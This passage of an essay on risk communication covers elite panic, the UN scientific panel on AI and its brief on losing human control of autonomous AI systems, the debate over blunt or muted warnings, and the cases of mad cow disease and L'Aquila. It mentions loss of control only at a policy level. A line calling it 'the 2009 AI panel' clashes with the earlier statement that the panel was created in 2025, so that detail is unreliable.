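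Officials' fear of panic can do harm. Caron Chess and Lee Clarke called this "elite panic" in a 2008 article. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, reports of violence, many of them false or exaggerated, led the mayor to move police from rescuing people to stopping looters.

Research on fires and floods undermines the usual argument for withholding bad news, which assumes that ordinary people become irrational when they hear it. But fires and floods are poor analogies for a hazard that might appear in ten years, because nobody can flee from it, so the research cannot show how voters or investors would respond.

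### The UN's attempt to warn calmly

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, modeled on the IPCC, the climate panel. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the panel with the slogan "Less hype, less fear".

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) set out to weigh the evidence without leaning towards optimism or pessimism. The report reflects a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. The panel describes benefits at length, from protein research to earlier detection of breast cancer. It also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Much as Collingridge did in 1980, it cautions that evidence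 clear enough to justify a decision may come too late to be of use.

Careful drafting gives a panel little control over its headlines. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, told reporters that it had been deliberately cautious, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She then summed up its findings by saying "control is not guaranteed". Newspapers still chose the starkest part for their headlines, as in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

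The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, of 21 September, examined the attack on Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. The weaker forms of the precautionary principle rest on the same reasoning. The panel's summary adds that the brief gives no probability or date, and that it offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. The press release used stronger language, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and dpa-AFX repeated the word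 "unravelling" in the opening sentence of its report.

At an event in New York the same day, a reporter asked members about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that Joëlle Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in keeping people calm about AI. Ressa, who does not share that interest, complained that people treated AI risk as either killer robots or nothing. Yoshua Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that people who shout can expect others to shout back. He was not asking for complacency, since a week later he and other researchers urged governments to prepare for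 an intelligence explosion.

### Whether muted language misleads

Other researchers think restraint gives the public a false picture. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so plainly. In his experience, listeners take a warning less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticises the *Nature* editorial on different grounds, arguing that risk managers must consider unlikely disasters as well as likely problems, so calling the subject fearmongering does not show how likely the disaster is.

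Climate science provides some evidence that caution can bias a whole field. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They suggested that a professional dislike of drama was partly responsible. A body modelled on the IPCC that required broad consensus could acquire the same bias, because a hazard that only a few members understand is easy to leave out. But the biologists at Asilomar overestimated the danger, so we cannot assume that a consensus about AI understates it.

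Words like "may" and "could" do not indicate how likely anything is, a simpler problem that the argument over tone obscures. "Catastrophe cannot be ruled out" and "this could kill us all" are both true whether the chance is 0.1 or 20 per cent. Experts can therefore mislead people by using the first sentence when they privately believe the higher figure, or the second when they believe the lower. Giving the number, along with how much experts disagree about it, would be more honest than either. The panel had reasons not to, since its members probably could not have agreed on a number, but readers have to guess what it meant.

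### Reassuring too soon

Britain's handling of mad cow disease shows what can happen when a government fears public alarm more than the hazard. In 1989 a scientific working party judged it most unlikely that the disease would affect people, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more than the caveat. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

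The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that the government had sincerely thought the risk remote and had not lied, but had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake that left people feeling betrayed. The campaign did not protect farmers in the end either, because beef sales collapsed in 1996 and the European Union banned British beef exports.

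In March 2009, after months of small tremors and an amateur's alarming predictions, officials convened a meeting of experts in the Italian city of L'Aquila, largely to calm residents. One official told a television interviewer that there was no danger. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people, and relatives later testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. Scientists could have told residents that they had no way to predict whether a major earthquake would follow.

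The 2009 AI panel made a milder version of this mistake when it advised scientists to reassure the public. Experts have an incentive to err this way because colleagues quickly criticise someone who raises a false alarm, but someone who gives false reassurance faces no consequences unless the disaster happens.

On this evidence, fear of public panic is a weak reason for secrecy. Other reasons can be stronger, such as keeping instructions for a dangerous virus away from people who might use them. That reason justifies withholding the instructions, but not the fact that the danger exists.

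### What nobody has measured

Nobody has tested how institutions respond to warnings as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested how individuals do. Researchers could count bills, hearings, grants and news stories about both present and future harms before and after a major warning, and compare the changes with those for a similar technology that had no such warning. They would need the comparison because events such as the release of ChatGPT can change all of these counts at once.

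Experiments could also run longer and compare the kinds of warning experts actually give. One group might read the UN panel's brief, another Coxon's statement, and a third the brief with a range of probabilities added. A month later, researchers could ask people in each group how likely they thought a catastrophe was, whether they trusted the source, and what they had done since. The results would support Soares if the brief left people believing that the risk was negligible, and Bengio if Coxon's statement made them stop listening.

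Warnings that experts decided not to give are the hardest cases to find. Historians can study Asilomar because Berg and his colleagues published their fears. If another group suspected a hazard but said nothing for fear of frightening people, there would be hardly any record of it unless the hazard turned out to be real. Committees could help by keeping minutes of any decision to withhold a warning, including the reasons, and releasing them after a fixed number of years.
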